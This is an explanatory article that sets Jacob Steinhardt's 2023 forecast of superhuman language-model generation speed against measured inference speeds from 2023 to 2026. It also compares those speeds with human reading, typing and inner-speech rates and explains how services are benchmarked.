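# How fast language models generate text: the 2023 projection of superhuman speed against measured inference

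## What the 2023 projection said

A large language model writes its answers one small piece at a time, so a user's wait depends on how long each piece takes. In April 2023 GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, wrote about as fast as people think in words. On June 7 of that year Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at UC Berkeley, published *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023), which describes a hypothetical "GPT2030" with the abilities, computing resources and speed he expected of language models in 2030. His median estimate was that it would process words 5 times as fast as a human thinks. A buyer who paid 5 times more per unit of computing could get 125 times human speed.

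Speed mattered in the post because Steinhardt multiplied it by the number of copies of a model that could run at once. He estimated that an organisation able to train GPT2030 could also run enough copies to do 1.8 million years of human work. At 5 times human speed, 1.8 million copies would finish that work in 2.4 months.

### Tokens, forward passes and two meanings of speed

The pieces of text, called tokens, can be single characters, parts of words, whole words or punctuation marks. In English, a token averages about three quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's help page *Understanding and counting tokens*. The number of tokens in the same passage varies with the model and the language.

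A model produces each token with a forward pass, which runs the text so far through all its layers once. Steinhardt had studied how long a forward pass takes in an earlier post, *How fast can we perform a forward pass*. A model handles a request in two phases. In the first, called prefill, it can process all the prompt's tokens in parallel. In the second, called decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on those before it.

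The two phases give users two different waits. Time to first token runs from sending the request to receiving the first token, and it includes network delay and queueing as well as prefill. Time per output token is the average wait for each later token. *Benchmarking Terminology for Large Language Model Serving* (Gaikwad, 2026), a draft vocabulary, defines it as the total time minus the time to first token, divided by the number of tokens after the first. At 50 milliseconds per token, a user receives 20 tokens per second, or about 900 English words a minute.

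Generation speed is the number of output tokens per second that one user receives, including any hidden reasoning tokens, which a model writes before its visible answer. Total throughput is the number of tokens per second that a machine produces for all its users together. It can be much higher than generation speed because operators usually run many requests through the model at once, which is called batching. *DeltaServe* (2026) describes each step as one forward pass over the whole batch, which yields one token for every active request. If a pass takes one second and serves 1,000 users, total throughput is 1,000 tokens per second, while each user's generation speed is one token per second.

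Larger batches also slow each pass. In *SiFAR*, Taneja, Saxena and colleagues (2026) ran two open models on eight Nvidia H200 chips and raised the batch from 1 request to 256. Each token took more than 3.5 times as long to arrive, while the machine's total output could still rise up to 70-fold. Steinhardt's figures of 5 and 125 are claims about generation speed.

### The April 2023 measurements

Steinhardt started from timings that Lev McKinney ran for the post. McKinney asked each model to count from 1 to n, for n from 100 to 1,900 in steps of 100. Most numbers take more than one token, so he cut each answer off at n tokens and recorded the elapsed time. He then fitted a straight line to the times. The intercept gives the start-up delay, and the slope gives the time per token once generation is under way.

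The separation matters most for short answers. Lian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Less LLM Serving*, write the average speed of a single request as

N / (time to first token + N × time per output token),

where N is the number of tokens generated. Take a hypothetical service with a one-second start-up delay and 10 milliseconds per token. Its steady speed is 100 tokens per second, but a 100-token answer takes two seconds and so averages only 50. A 1,900-token answer averages 95. McKinney's slope recovers the 100.

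He timed GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo, the cheaper model behind ChatGPT, through OpenAI's public programming interface. He also ran Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI, on a single Nvidia A100 chip for comparison. The last column shows each speed divided by Steinhardt's figure for human thinking speed, 500 tokens a minute.

| Model | Tokens per minute | Tokens per second | Human multiple |
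|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 493 | 8.2 | 1.0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 1,641 | 27 | 3.3 |
| Pythia, 12 billion parameters | 1,801 | 30 | 3.6 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 2,659 | 44 | 5.3 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 4,568 | 76 | 9.1 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 7,040 | 117 | 14 |
| Pythia, 410 million | 11,039 | 184 | 22 |
| Pythia, 160 million | 21,580 | 360 | 43 |
| Pythia, 70 million | 31,809 | 530 | 64 |

Within the Pythia family, a model k times larger ran slower by a factor of about k to the power 0.6, so a model with ten times the parameters ran about four times slower. Steinhardt took the small models' speed as evidence that much faster generation was possible, and inferred from the trend that bigger future models might be slower unless hardware and software made up the difference.

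Steinhardt noted that Nvidia had reported about 80 tokens per second on an A100 for a model comparable to the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, nearly double McKinney's result. The results for the open and commercial models are also not fully comparable, because McKinney had the A100 to himself, while OpenAI's machines were serving other customers at the same time. Fitting a line removes a fixed delay but not the slowdown from sharing. Gaikwad warns against directly comparing a bare model with a public service for reasons like this.

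Comparing the 2023 results with present-day ones raises two further problems. First, some services use speculative decoding, in which a method that takes little compute drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in one forward pass. Drafts succeed more often on predictable text, such as a count, so McKinney's counting task would probably overstate the usual speed of such a service. *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*, from Artificial Analysis, a company that times commercial models, calls for varied prompts because speculative decoding makes speed depend on the type of output. Second, since November 3, 2026 Artificial Analysis has divided a request's output tokens by its full duration, including the time to first token, so its figures for a given service should be somewhat lower than a slope like McKinney's.

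### The forecast for default speed

Steinhardt assumed that humans think at 380 words per minute, a figure from research on inner speech. At four tokens for every three words, that is about 500 tokens per minute, or 8.3 per second. His median of 5 times human speed is therefore about 42 tokens per second. He gave a range of 0.5 to 20 times human speed, or roughly 4 to 167 tokens per second.

The range runs from the 25th to the 75th percentile of his estimate, giving an even chance that the true value lies outside it. Steinhardt added that the range was probably too narrow, since he had not allowed for scenarios outside his main line of thought. He also doubted the conversion from words to tokens and suspected that two tokens per word might be more accurate. At that rate, human thinking would run at nearly 13 tokens per second and the median forecast would be about 63.

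His reasons for expecting faster models were partly commercial. Companies want their models to be comfortable to use, which means at least faster than people read, and GPT-4 had already reached about 12 tokens per second in the week before he published. He also saw a good deal of technical headroom:

- early exiting, where a model skips its remaining layers once the next token is clear
- sparse attention, where each token draws on only part of the preceding text
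- splitting one model across many chips
- better chips.

The opposing factor was model size, especially depth. Operators can split a wide layer across several chips that work simultaneously, but the layers have to run in sequence, so every added layer adds time.

Hardware changes both helped and hurt generation speed. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip moves data from memory to its arithmetic units, rose from 720 gigabytes per second on Nvidia's P100 of 2016 to 3,072 on the H100 of 2022. In Steinhardt's table, arithmetic speed grew several times more. A chip that computes this fast needs bigger blocks of work to stay busy, which limits how finely an operator can divide a model without wasting capacity. Steinhardt's index of the speed available from the finest efficient division was 7.2 million for the H100 and 87 million for the larger-memory A100.

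Steinhardt's speed forecast does not really follow the method his post recommends, which is to measure a historical rate of progress and extend it. He spent more than ten hours on trends in model size and chip design and was still very uncertain which would have the larger effect. He settled on a median of 5 because he thought further increases would bring diminishing practical benefits from about that point, so the median is largely a guess about what customers would want.

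For chat, the guess of 42 tokens per second looks reasonable, even generous, because it exceeds both human reading speed and the industry's target. Taneja and colleagues put human reading at 4 to 7 tokens per second and accept that faster output helps a reader little. Lian and colleagues give 10 to 20 tokens per second as the industry's target for fluent output.

Reading speed does not limit how fast generation is useful for software agents, which call a model repeatedly during a task, or for models that reason at length before they answer, because nobody reads most of those tokens as they appear. Taneja and colleagues argue that generation speed now matters more, because delays add up over thousands of unread tokens. Lian and colleagues disagree, arguing that when many agents run at once, total throughput determines how soon the tasks finish, so operators should stop reducing it to keep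 individual responses quick. Both can be right about different customers. Someone waiting on one long chain of reasoning gains from every extra token per second, while a company with a thousand independent jobs may do better with slower and cheaper copies.

### The forecast for purchasable speed

The figure of 125 comes from a rule in Steinhardt's earlier post, which he derived from how chips divide up matrix multiplications. Under this rule, an operator can generate text k² times as fast by accepting a k-fold loss of total throughput. With k = 5, each token takes 5 times as much computing capacity and arrives 25 times as fast. This raises the default of 5 times human speed to 125 times, or about 1,040 tokens per second. Steinhardt thought the rule would hold up to speed-ups of at least 100-fold, so he did not regard 125 times human speed as a ceiling.

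The rule replaces k³ ordinary copies with one fast copy, so the 1.8 million copies at 5 times human speed would become 14,400 at 125 times human speed. An early version of the post gave 360,000 copies at the higher speed, but Tom Davidson, another forecaster of AI progress, caught the error.

Either forecast could be wrong while the other is right. Default speed might reach 42 tokens per second without anyone selling a 25-fold acceleration for 5 times the cost, or the acceleration might work but the default speed be much slower or faster than Steinhardt expected. He gave no separate range for the figure of 125 times human speed. Applying the same 25-fold gain to the ends of his default range gives 12.5 to 500 times human speed, or roughly 100 to 4,200 tokens per second.

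Steinhardt used "default" to mean the speed of a model whose operator runs the chips for maximum total throughput. Commercial services generally give up some throughput so that users wait less. Lian and colleagues tested a 32-billion-parameter model with long prompts and many simultaneous agents, and found that typical production settings cut total throughput from 5,130 to 4,260 tokens per second. Customers on an ordinary subscription or standard price may therefore already be paying for slightly more than this default speed.

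Both forecasts are for 2030. A measurement from December 2026 can show whether models are on course to meet them or already have, but a shortfall would not refute them. Models that meet them early could also fall short again if developers use later hardware gains to run larger models.

### A sped-up worker

Steinhardt expected GPT2030 to fail at some tasks that people find easy and to master others that they find hard. He warned against picturing it as a sped-up human and preferred the phrase "sped-up worker", because its skill profile might be counterintuitive. Speed would still have a large effect on the tasks it could do. At 125 times human speed, an eight-hour day of thinking takes about four minutes.

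Steinhardt also doubted that a model's words and a person's words are comparable units. A model writes while it "thinks", and its output may be computer code or an argument with references, which a person would produce far more slowly than 380 words a minute. The estimated multiple of human speed is therefore too low. But the models of 2023 were wordy, and each of their words conveyed less than a word of human thought, which often comes in compressed fragments. He expected that training could reduce the wordiness, though perhaps not to the human level.

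Speed would also be of limited use to a model that could not work alone for long. In 2023, by his account, models got stuck after a few thousand tokens of reasoning. He guessed, very roughly, that GPT2030 could do several days of human-equivalent work before it needed a reset or outside correction. Somebody would then have to step in every several hours at 5 times human speed, and after well under an hour at 125 times.

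## How fast people read, speak and think in words

Steinhardt chose his figure of 380 words a minute because most of the five numbers he considered lay between 300 and 400. His post gives 300 words a minute for reading and 160 for speaking, both from a 2009 review by the psychologists Keith Rayner and Charles Clifton. The same review reports that people can follow speech at twice its normal rate or more, so he put listening at about 400. For thinking, he took two figures from Rodney Korba's study of inner speech: 380 words a minute for the fragments in which people think, and about 4,200 for the same thoughts expanded into full sentences.

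### Reading, listening and speaking

In *How many words do we read per minute?*, Brysbaert (2024) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute and fiction at 260. Fiction is faster to read because its words are shorter. Most adults read non-fiction at 175 to 300 words a minute, so 300 is probably too high for a typical speed.

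The higher figure comes largely from tests that were small, short or easy. In 1901 Edmund Huey timed 20 students reading pages from an interesting novel and got two measurements, 321 and 355 words a minute. Miles Tinker later got just over 300 with 30-word paragraphs written at primary-school level. A table that Rayner published in 1978 and reused in 2016 covers ten skilled readers, who averaged 308. Students who take the Nelson-Denny test, which uses passages from school and college textbooks, average about 250.

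Much of the limit on reading speed comes from the eye. In a rough calculation that Brysbaert quotes, a reader takes in about seven letters each time the eye pauses, which happens about four times a second. That makes 1,680 letters a minute, or 280 words at six characters each, including the space.

Steinhardt's figure for speaking fits the evidence better. Narrators read audiobooks at 140 to 180 words a minute, and across 77 studies people reading aloud averaged 183. His figure for listening looks too high. According to *A Lingering Question Addressed*, several studies found that comprehension stays good up to about 275 words a minute. For some material, comprehension drops at much lower speeds. In one experiment that Brysbaert describes, any increase in the speed of a formal lecture reduced listeners' comprehension.

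With these corrections, the estimates for reading and listening fall to roughly 240 to 275 words a minute, and few estimates remain close to Korba's 380. If Steinhardt had used 250 words a minute for human speed, every model would have scored about one and a half times as high. His choice was therefore cautious in that it makes models look slower compared with people.

### Typing

People write far more slowly than they read. Dhakal, Feit and colleagues (2018), in *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes*, asked 168,960 volunteers to memorise and then type 15 short English sentences. They averaged 52 words a minute, counting five characters as a word. The fastest tenth typed more than about 78 words a minute, and a few people reached 120 or more. On phones, the fastest of about 37,000 volunteers reached 85 words a minute, according to the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence's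 article *Smartphone typing speeds catching up with keyboards* (2019).

The keyboard volunteers came from a typing-test website, and 72% of them had taken a typing course, so they may well type faster than the general public. They were also copying text, and people usually take longer when they have to decide what to write, so 52 words a minute is a generous estimate of how fast people compose.

### Inner speech

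Korba's paper, *The Rate of Inner Speech*, dates from 1990, although Steinhardt's post gives 2016. Korba had people solve problems silently, report the words that had gone through their heads, and then spell out the same thought in full. The reported words came to 380 per minute of thinking, and the full statements to 4,200. Both rates use the same thinking time, so the full statements were about 11 times as long as the reported words. The higher rate counts words that people added when they spelled the thought out, so nobody in the study thought 4,200 words in a minute.

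Grandchamp, Rapin and colleagues (2019), in *The ConDialInt Model*, explain how inner speech can be so compressed. A speaker first settles on a meaning, then finds words and grammar for it, and finally plans the movements of the mouth. Inner speech can stop at any of these stages. If it stops early, it may be a few key words, or a meaning with hardly any words. If it reaches the last stage, the person hears whole sentences in an inner voice. The same person may move between these forms as a task gets harder or emotions change, so a single rate can describe only one kind of inner speech.

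People seem to produce whole sentences in their heads at close to speaking speed. Netsell, Kleinsasser and Daniel (2016), in *The rate of expanded inner speech during spontaneous sentence productions*, asked 20 adults to produce the first sentence that came to mind, sometimes silently and sometimes aloud, and to time themselves. The silent sentences were only slightly faster, and the researchers attributed the difference to the time it takes to move the mouth. The study was small, and the researchers said that self-timing needed checking against physical measurements. Even so, timing errors seem unlikely to account for the more than 20-fold gap between ordinary speech and 4,200 words a minute.

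The two studies do not really contradict each other, because they use "expanded" in different senses. Netsell's participants formed complete sentences in their heads, so their rate shows how fast people experience sentences. Korba's participants completed their sentences afterwards, so the figure of 4,200 is better understood as an estimate of how much text it would take to explain a minute of thought to someone else.

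Adults also differ in how much inner speech they report, from nearly constant to none. People with little inner speech still think, but counting words can't measure how fast they do it.

### Ten bits per second

Information theory lets us compare human activities in bits instead of words. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. Their main example is an expert typist who copies 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives about 10 bits per second. Typists slow down sharply when they copy random letters, which they cannot predict.

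Zheng and Meister also looked at tasks that separate perception from movement, because typing speed might be limited only by the fingers. In one blindfolded Rubik's cube solve, the competitor studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds before starting. A cube has about 2 to the power 65 possible arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits, at nearly 12 bits per second. A champion who memorised a shuffled deck of cards in 12.74 seconds reached about 18 bits per second, and one who memorised binary digits for five minutes reached about 5 bits per second.

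The estimate is rough. Zheng and Meister's own table includes 39 bits per second for speech in 17 languages, 28 to 45 for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. They argue that the speech figure is too high because it doesn't account for much of the redundancy in language. Their reading figure also looks high beside Brysbaert's result of 238 words a minute, which is about 20 bits per second at five characters a word and one bit a character.

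Other researchers have disputed the number more than the general finding. Angle, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, puts the limit on perception and behaviour at under 50 bits per second. He was writing for Paradromics, a brain-implant company that has a stake in the question because Zheng and Meister predict that implants will not let people communicate much faster than they already do. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but said that counting unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates (Case Western Reserve University, *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study estimating the human brain's information*, 2025). Zheng and Meister had also considered unconscious perception and argued that it adds very little lasting information. Sauerbrei's objection matters less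 for a comparison with language models, since walking has no counterpart in generated text.

The bit rates also give reason to doubt that people think at 4,200 words a minute. If each character of Korba's full sentences carried one bit, his participants would have been thinking at 350 bits per second, seven times Angle's limit. At the same rate per character, the 380 words a minute of fragments come to about 32 bits per second, in line with the higher entries in Zheng and Meister's table. However, fragments are less predictable than ordinary English and probably carry more than one bit per character. Most of the extra words in the full sentences were presumably ones a listener could have guessed, or background the thinker already knew.

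### One model against every baseline

At three words for every four tokens, a model that generates 50 tokens per second writes 2,250 words a minute. At 750 tokens per second, it writes 33,750 words a minute. The last two columns divide these speeds by each human rate.

| Human activity | Words per minute | Model at 50 tokens per second | Model at 750 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing, average volunteer | 52 | 43 times | 649 times |
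| Typing, expert | 120 | 19 times | 281 times |
| Speaking | 160 | 14 times | 211 times |
| Reading non-fiction silently | 238 | 9.5 times | 142 times |
| Listening, near the upper limit | 275 | 8.2 times | 123 times |
| Thinking, in fragments | 380 | 5.9 times | 89 times |
| Thinking, expanded into sentences | 4,200 | 0.54 times | 8.0 times |

The two models generate text 6 and 90 times as fast as people think, using Steinhardt's rounded figure of 500 tokens a minute for human thought. At one bit per character, the slower model produces about 190 bits per second, which is 19 times Zheng and Meister's figure for people and nearly 4 times Angle's upper limit. The faster model, at 750 tokens per second, produces about 2,800 bits per second. By this crude measure, it has already reached the "cognition at kilobits/s" that Zheng and Meister expected of machines. The measure assumes that a model's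 text carries as much information per character as ordinary English.

All these multiples shrink if a word takes more tokens. Steinhardt suspected that it does, partly because models tend to use complex words with prefixes and suffixes. At three tokens to two words, 50 tokens per second is 2,000 words a minute, or 5.3 times the speed of thinking in fragments. At two tokens to one word, it is 1,500 words a minute, or 3.9 times. The faster model's multiple drops from 89 to 79 at the first ratio and 59 at the second. The worst case reduces the multiples by a third, while they differ about 80-fold between the top and bottom rows of the table.

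### Which baseline fits which comparison

Typing is the natural baseline for writing. A model at 50 tokens per second produces a 1,000-word memo in 27 seconds. The average volunteer would need 19 minutes to copy the same memo, and a person dictating it at 160 words a minute would need a little over six. The human times understate how long a person would take to write the memo, because they leave out most of the work of deciding what it should say. The model's time leaves out any hidden reasoning.

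Someone who reads a model's answer as it arrives needs about 5 tokens per second, based on Brysbaert's average reading speed for non-fiction. His usual range of 175 to 300 words a minute converts to 3.9 to 6.7 tokens per second, close to the 4 to 7 that Taneja and colleagues used. At 50 tokens per second, text arrives nearly ten times faster than most people can read it. The model processes its prompt in parallel, so dividing its generation speed by a human reading rate would greatly understate its advantage at reading.

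The most defensible available figure for human reasoning is 380 words a minute, though it depends heavily on one old study of what people said they had been thinking. It fits best when a model's reasoning is as terse as a person's inner speech. For reasoning in complete sentences, the two available figures lead to opposite conclusions. Netsell and colleagues' results suggest a human rate a little above speaking speed, which would make the slower model more than ten times as fast as a person. Korba's figure of 4,200 words a minute would make it a little over half as fast. Which comparison is fairer depends on whether a model gets as much reasoning done per word as a person does.

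Comparing one person with one stream of text is at least reasonable, because a single rate accounts for all of a person's verbal reasoning. Zheng and Meister point out that people can follow only one line of thought at a time, and that even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another.

Whether Steinhardt's forecast of 5 times human speed counts as superhuman depends on which of these baselines is used. It amounts to 1,900 words a minute, which is 12 times as fast as speech and 8 times as fast as reading, but less than half of Korba's rate of 4,200 for expanded thought. His figure of 125 times amounts to 47,500 words a minute, which would be superhuman on any of these baselines and about 11 times Korba's rate.

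## Measured generation speeds from 2023 to 2026

In late 2026, most companies' strongest models generated about 45 to 110 tokens per second at standard speed, which is 5 to 13 times Steinhardt's figure for human thinking. OpenAI also offered faster versions of some of its strongest models, and the quickest reached up to 750 tokens per second, or 90 times his figure. A few open or smaller models on specialised chips ran even faster.

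These figures are approximate. Independent testers publish typical speeds, while sellers usually advertise maximums, and the two can differ by a third. Testers also get different results for the same model.

### How Artificial Analysis measures speed

Most of the independent figures come from Artificial Analysis, which tests commercial services every six hours. It sends each service prompts of about 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens, and multi-step tasks in which the model uses tools. Many requests run at once, as in normal use. For each type of work, the company takes the median result from each run and averages those medians over five days. It then averages across the types of work to get one headline speed. According to its *Benchmarking Methodology*, the aim is to show the speed customers experience, which may be well below the hardware's maximum.

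The speed of models that reason before answering is easy to mismeasure. Suppose a model writes 500 hidden tokens in 10 seconds and then a 100-token answer in 2 seconds. It has generated 600 tokens in 12 seconds, or 50 per second. Dividing only the answer's 100 tokens by the full 12 seconds gives about 8 per second, which is about the speed of human thought. Dividing all 600 tokens by the 2 seconds spent writing the answer gives 300. Artificial Analysis now counts all the tokens and times the whole request, which would give 50 here. It excludes the time tools take to run.

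The method for calculating the headline speed changed on November 3, 2026, so older and newer figures are not strictly comparable. The older figure was the median speed for 10,000-token prompts over three days. The newer figure also covers 100,000-token prompts, which take longer to process, and includes that processing time.

The change may have affected some companies' models more than others, judging by a test in Epoch AI's *GPT and Claude show different long-context latency scaling*. The researchers turned off reasoning in four models and measured time to first token for prompts of different lengths. They fitted each model's results with a curve of the form

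α + βx + γx²,

where x is the length of the prompt. For Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 the result was close to a straight line, so each extra token added about the same delay. The curves for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra bent upwards, so each extra token added more delay than the one before. Long prompts may therefore lower the measured speed of OpenAI's models more than that of Anthropic's.

Artificial Analysis also changed how it counts tokens. It used to count the tokens in every answer with one of OpenAI's tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens, but now uses each provider's own count. A model whose tokenizer cuts text into smaller pieces will look faster under the new rule, even though users don't receive words any sooner.

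This may have helped Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* puts the previous model at 55 to 69 tokens per second under the older method, depending on the amount of reasoning requested. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* puts the new model at 103 with the most reasoning. Anthropic claimed a gain of up to 30%, according to Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). That would raise 69 tokens per second to only about 90.

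A service could recognise test requests and treat them better than ordinary ones. Artificial Analysis forbids this, including running its requests in smaller batches than other customers get. It also compares results from its main account with results from independent accounts. It counts failed requests as a speed of zero, so an unreliable service can score lower than its speed on successful requests.

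Artificial Analysis tests whole machines separately, using prompts and answers of 1,000 tokens each. It starts timing at the first token and reports total throughput as well as the speed of each request. A figure from these tests can therefore be higher than the speed a customer would see, even when both figures come from the same company.

### Gateways and changes after release

OpenRouter is a gateway that gives developers access to many companies' models through one connection, so it can time real customers' requests. O'Shei (2026), in *Gemini 4 Neon shows how speed skews arena scores*, reports that OpenRouter served Google's Gemini 4 Neon at 127 tokens per second and the slightly older Gemini 4 Carbon at 46. *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives about 110 and 57. Both sources put Neon well ahead, but their figures differ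 by 15 to 20% on each model, with OpenRouter's higher for Neon and lower for Carbon. A gap of that size between two models measured in different tests might not reflect a real difference in speed.

The disagreement is larger for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists 45 to 49 tokens per second, depending on the amount of reasoning. On another gateway, Vercel's *GPT-6 Astra (Fast)* lists a median of 79 tokens per second for an OpenAI model with the same price and release date as the standard version. Vercel's customers may send different kinds of requests, or the two companies may treat hidden tokens and the initial wait differently.

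Even a single tester's figures for GPT-6 Astra vary. Artificial Analysis measured the model at its highest reasoning setting at 71 tokens per second under its older method, 54 in another reading, and 45 under its newer method. The change of method could explain much of the difference. In tasks with many steps, a model may write only a few hundred tokens at a time, so any wait before each reply has a large effect on average speed. A service that generates a steady 71 tokens per second would average 52 on a 200-token reply if a one-second wait before the first token were counted. Demand may also affect the figures, since operators can put more users into each batch at busy times.

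A model's generation speed can fall sharply after launch. GPT-4-1106-preview, released in November 2023, initially generated about 50 tokens per second, or 6 times human speed, but later only about 20, or 2.4 times human speed, probably because more customers were sharing the machines. Measurements from a model's first weeks may therefore overstate its later speed.

### The launch of OpenAI's speed tiers

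On August 13, 2026, OpenAI announced Ultrafast, a speed tier that runs GPT-5.6 Sol, then its most capable model, faster and at a higher price. Ultrafast runs on Cerebras chips and generates up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times the standard speed, according to OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026). Those two maximums imply a standard speed of about 54 tokens per second. Before Ultrafast, customers who wanted responses this fast usually had to use a smaller or more specialised model.

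OpenAI first opened the tier to selected customers and planned to widen access as capacity grew. It recommended Ultrafast for work where someone is waiting, such as diagnosing a failure during an outage or helping a customer by voice. Its own researchers used to start experiments in the evening and read the results the next morning. With Ultrafast, they began to run several rounds of experiments in a working day.

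By October 1, OpenAI also had an Ultrafast tier for GPT-6 Astra, this one running on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. It was available to developers through the API and to some users of ChatGPT Work and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Philippe Tillet, who leads inference at OpenAI, said the company's models had become very good at programming Nvidia's chips and that Astra could write fast code for them.

Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol both have a maximum of 300 tokens per second, less than half that of GPT-5.6 Sol. *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026) describes Astra's tier as up to 8 times as fast as standard. Artificial Analysis measured standard speeds of 45 to 49 tokens per second. Eight times those speeds would be 360 to 392 tokens per second, but the 300 maximum is only 6 to 7 times as fast.

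Typical speeds may be well below the advertised maximum. Inception, a company that makes unusually fast models, claimed 1,009 tokens per second for its Mercury 2. Artificial Analysis measured about 655, according to AI := Driven (2026), a site that tracks AI releases. If GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast fell short by the same proportion, it would run at about 490 tokens per second, or 58 times human speed. However, one model is weak evidence for such an adjustment.

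Nobody appears to have published an independent measurement of Ultrafast. The closest figure is Vercel's median of 84 tokens per second for Fast, a separate tier of GPT-6 Astra. That is only 6% above the 79 Vercel lists for what is almost certainly the standard version. The comparison is crude because the two groups of customers may send very different requests, but such a small gain is a reason to wait for tests before treating advertised maximums as ordinary speeds.

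Anthropic sells a similar option called fast mode, which its *Claude Fable 5.2* lists as up to 2.5 times standard speed. At 2.5 times the measured 103 tokens per second, fast mode would generate about 260 tokens per second, or 31 times human speed.

### Speeds since 2023

In March 2026, Dataconomy's *GPT-5.2 (Non-reasoning)* republished an Artificial Analysis figure of 64.3 tokens per second for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with reasoning turned off. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives a 2026 figure of 52.8 tokens per second for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

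In the table, "average" marks a speed measured with the current Artificial Analysis method, which averages medians over several days. "Reported" marks a published speed that could be typical or a best result.

| Model | Date | Tokens per second | Human multiple | Source and type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Flagships at standard speed* | | | | |
| GPT-4 | April 2023 | 8.2 | 1.0 | McKinney, fitted slope |
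| GPT-4-1106-preview | From November 2023 | 50, later 20 | 6.0, later 2.4 | Reported |
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | March 2026 | 64 | 7.7 | Dataconomy, median |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2026 | 53 | 6.3 | *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | August 2026 | about 54 | 6.4 | Implied by OpenAI's maximums |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Autumn 2026 | 55–69 | 6.6–8.3 | Artificial Analysis, median |
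| GPT-6.1 Sol | October 2026 | about 50 | 6.0 | Reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 45–49 | 5.4–5.9 | Artificial Analysis, average |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 2026 | about 57 | 6.8 | Artificial Analysis, average |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 103 | 12 | Artificial Analysis, average |
| Gemini 4 Neon | November 2026 | about 110 | 13 | Artificial Analysis, average |
| *Flagships on speed tiers* | | | | |
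| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | August 2026 | up to 750 | up to 90 | OpenAI, maximum |
| GPT-6 Astra, Ultrafast | October 2026 | up to 300 | up to 36 | Advertised maximum |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, speed tier | October 2026 | up to 300 | up to 36 | Advertised maximum |
| GPT-6 Astra, Fast | Autumn 2026 | 84 | 10 | Vercel, median |
| Claude Fable 5.2, fast mode | November 2026 | up to about 260 | up to 31 | Anthropic's maximum gain applied to the measured speed |
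| *Open or smaller models on special chips* | | | | |
| Llama 3.1 405B | November 2024 | 969 | 116 | Cerebras, reported |
| Llama 4 Maverick | May 2025 | above 2,500 | above 300 | Cerebras, reported |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | February 2026 | above 1,000 | above 120 | OpenAI, reported |
| Kimi K2.6 | 2026 | 981 | 118 | Reported |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2026 | 3,431 | 412 | Reported |

GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, is missing because there is no reliable speed figure for it. OpenAI says in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the model gets better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. That would shorten the wait even if each token took as long as before.

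The standard speed of OpenAI's flagship model rose sixfold between April and November 2023 and has barely changed since. GPT-4-1106-preview at its launch, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra all ran at around 50 tokens per second, a little above Steinhardt's median forecast of 42 for 2030. Models thus reached that forecast within about five months of his post, although GPT-4-1106-preview later fell below it.

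The lack of progress since then probably reflects what companies chose to offer more than what was technically possible. The team behind vLLM, free software for running models, reported a best speed of 230 tokens per second for one user of the open model DeepSeek V3.2. The team said most other hosts of that model reported less than a quarter of that speed. Model size can't explain the gap, since the hosts all ran the same model. However, the team was promoting its own software and reported its best result, not a typical one.

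This fits Steinhardt's reason for choosing 5, that companies would gain little in practice from going much faster. They could instead use better chips and software to run larger models or serve more customers.

Two of the November releases, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon, break the pattern. They run at 12 and 13 times human speed, more than double Steinhardt's median but still within his range of 0.5 to 20. Neon is nearly twice as fast as Carbon and scores slightly higher on Artificial Analysis's main test of ability, so Google did not sacrifice ability for speed. The increase may not last, because both figures come from the models' first weeks. If each lost 60% of its speed, as GPT-4-1106-preview did, they would run at 41 and 44 tokens per second, almost exactly at Steinhardt's median.

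Companies may also have more reason to exceed that median than he expected. According to an analysis that O'Shei describes, speed influenced votes nearly as much as ability did on Agent Duel, a leaderboard where people choose between two anonymous models. This was mainly because people often voted before the models had finished. A company that wants to rank well there has an incentive to generate text much faster than anyone can read it.

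The speeds customers can buy have changed less steadily. Among flagship models, only GPT-5.6 Sol has come close to 125 times human speed. Its advertised maximum is 90 times human speed, for a service that began as a limited preview. The tiers that followed in October reach at most 36 times human speed. OpenAI has not disclosed the size of GPT-6 Astra, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop comes from a larger model and how much from the move to different chips.

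All the speeds above 100 times human in the table belong to open or smaller models. Gemma 4 31B, with 31 billion parameters, is the fastest, but small models were already fast in 2023, when the smallest Pythia model reached 64 times human speed on one ordinary chip. Speed also seems to go with low price. Vercel's list includes an OpenAI model at one-fiftieth of Astra's standard input price with a median of 289 tokens per second, almost Astra's Ultrafast maximum.

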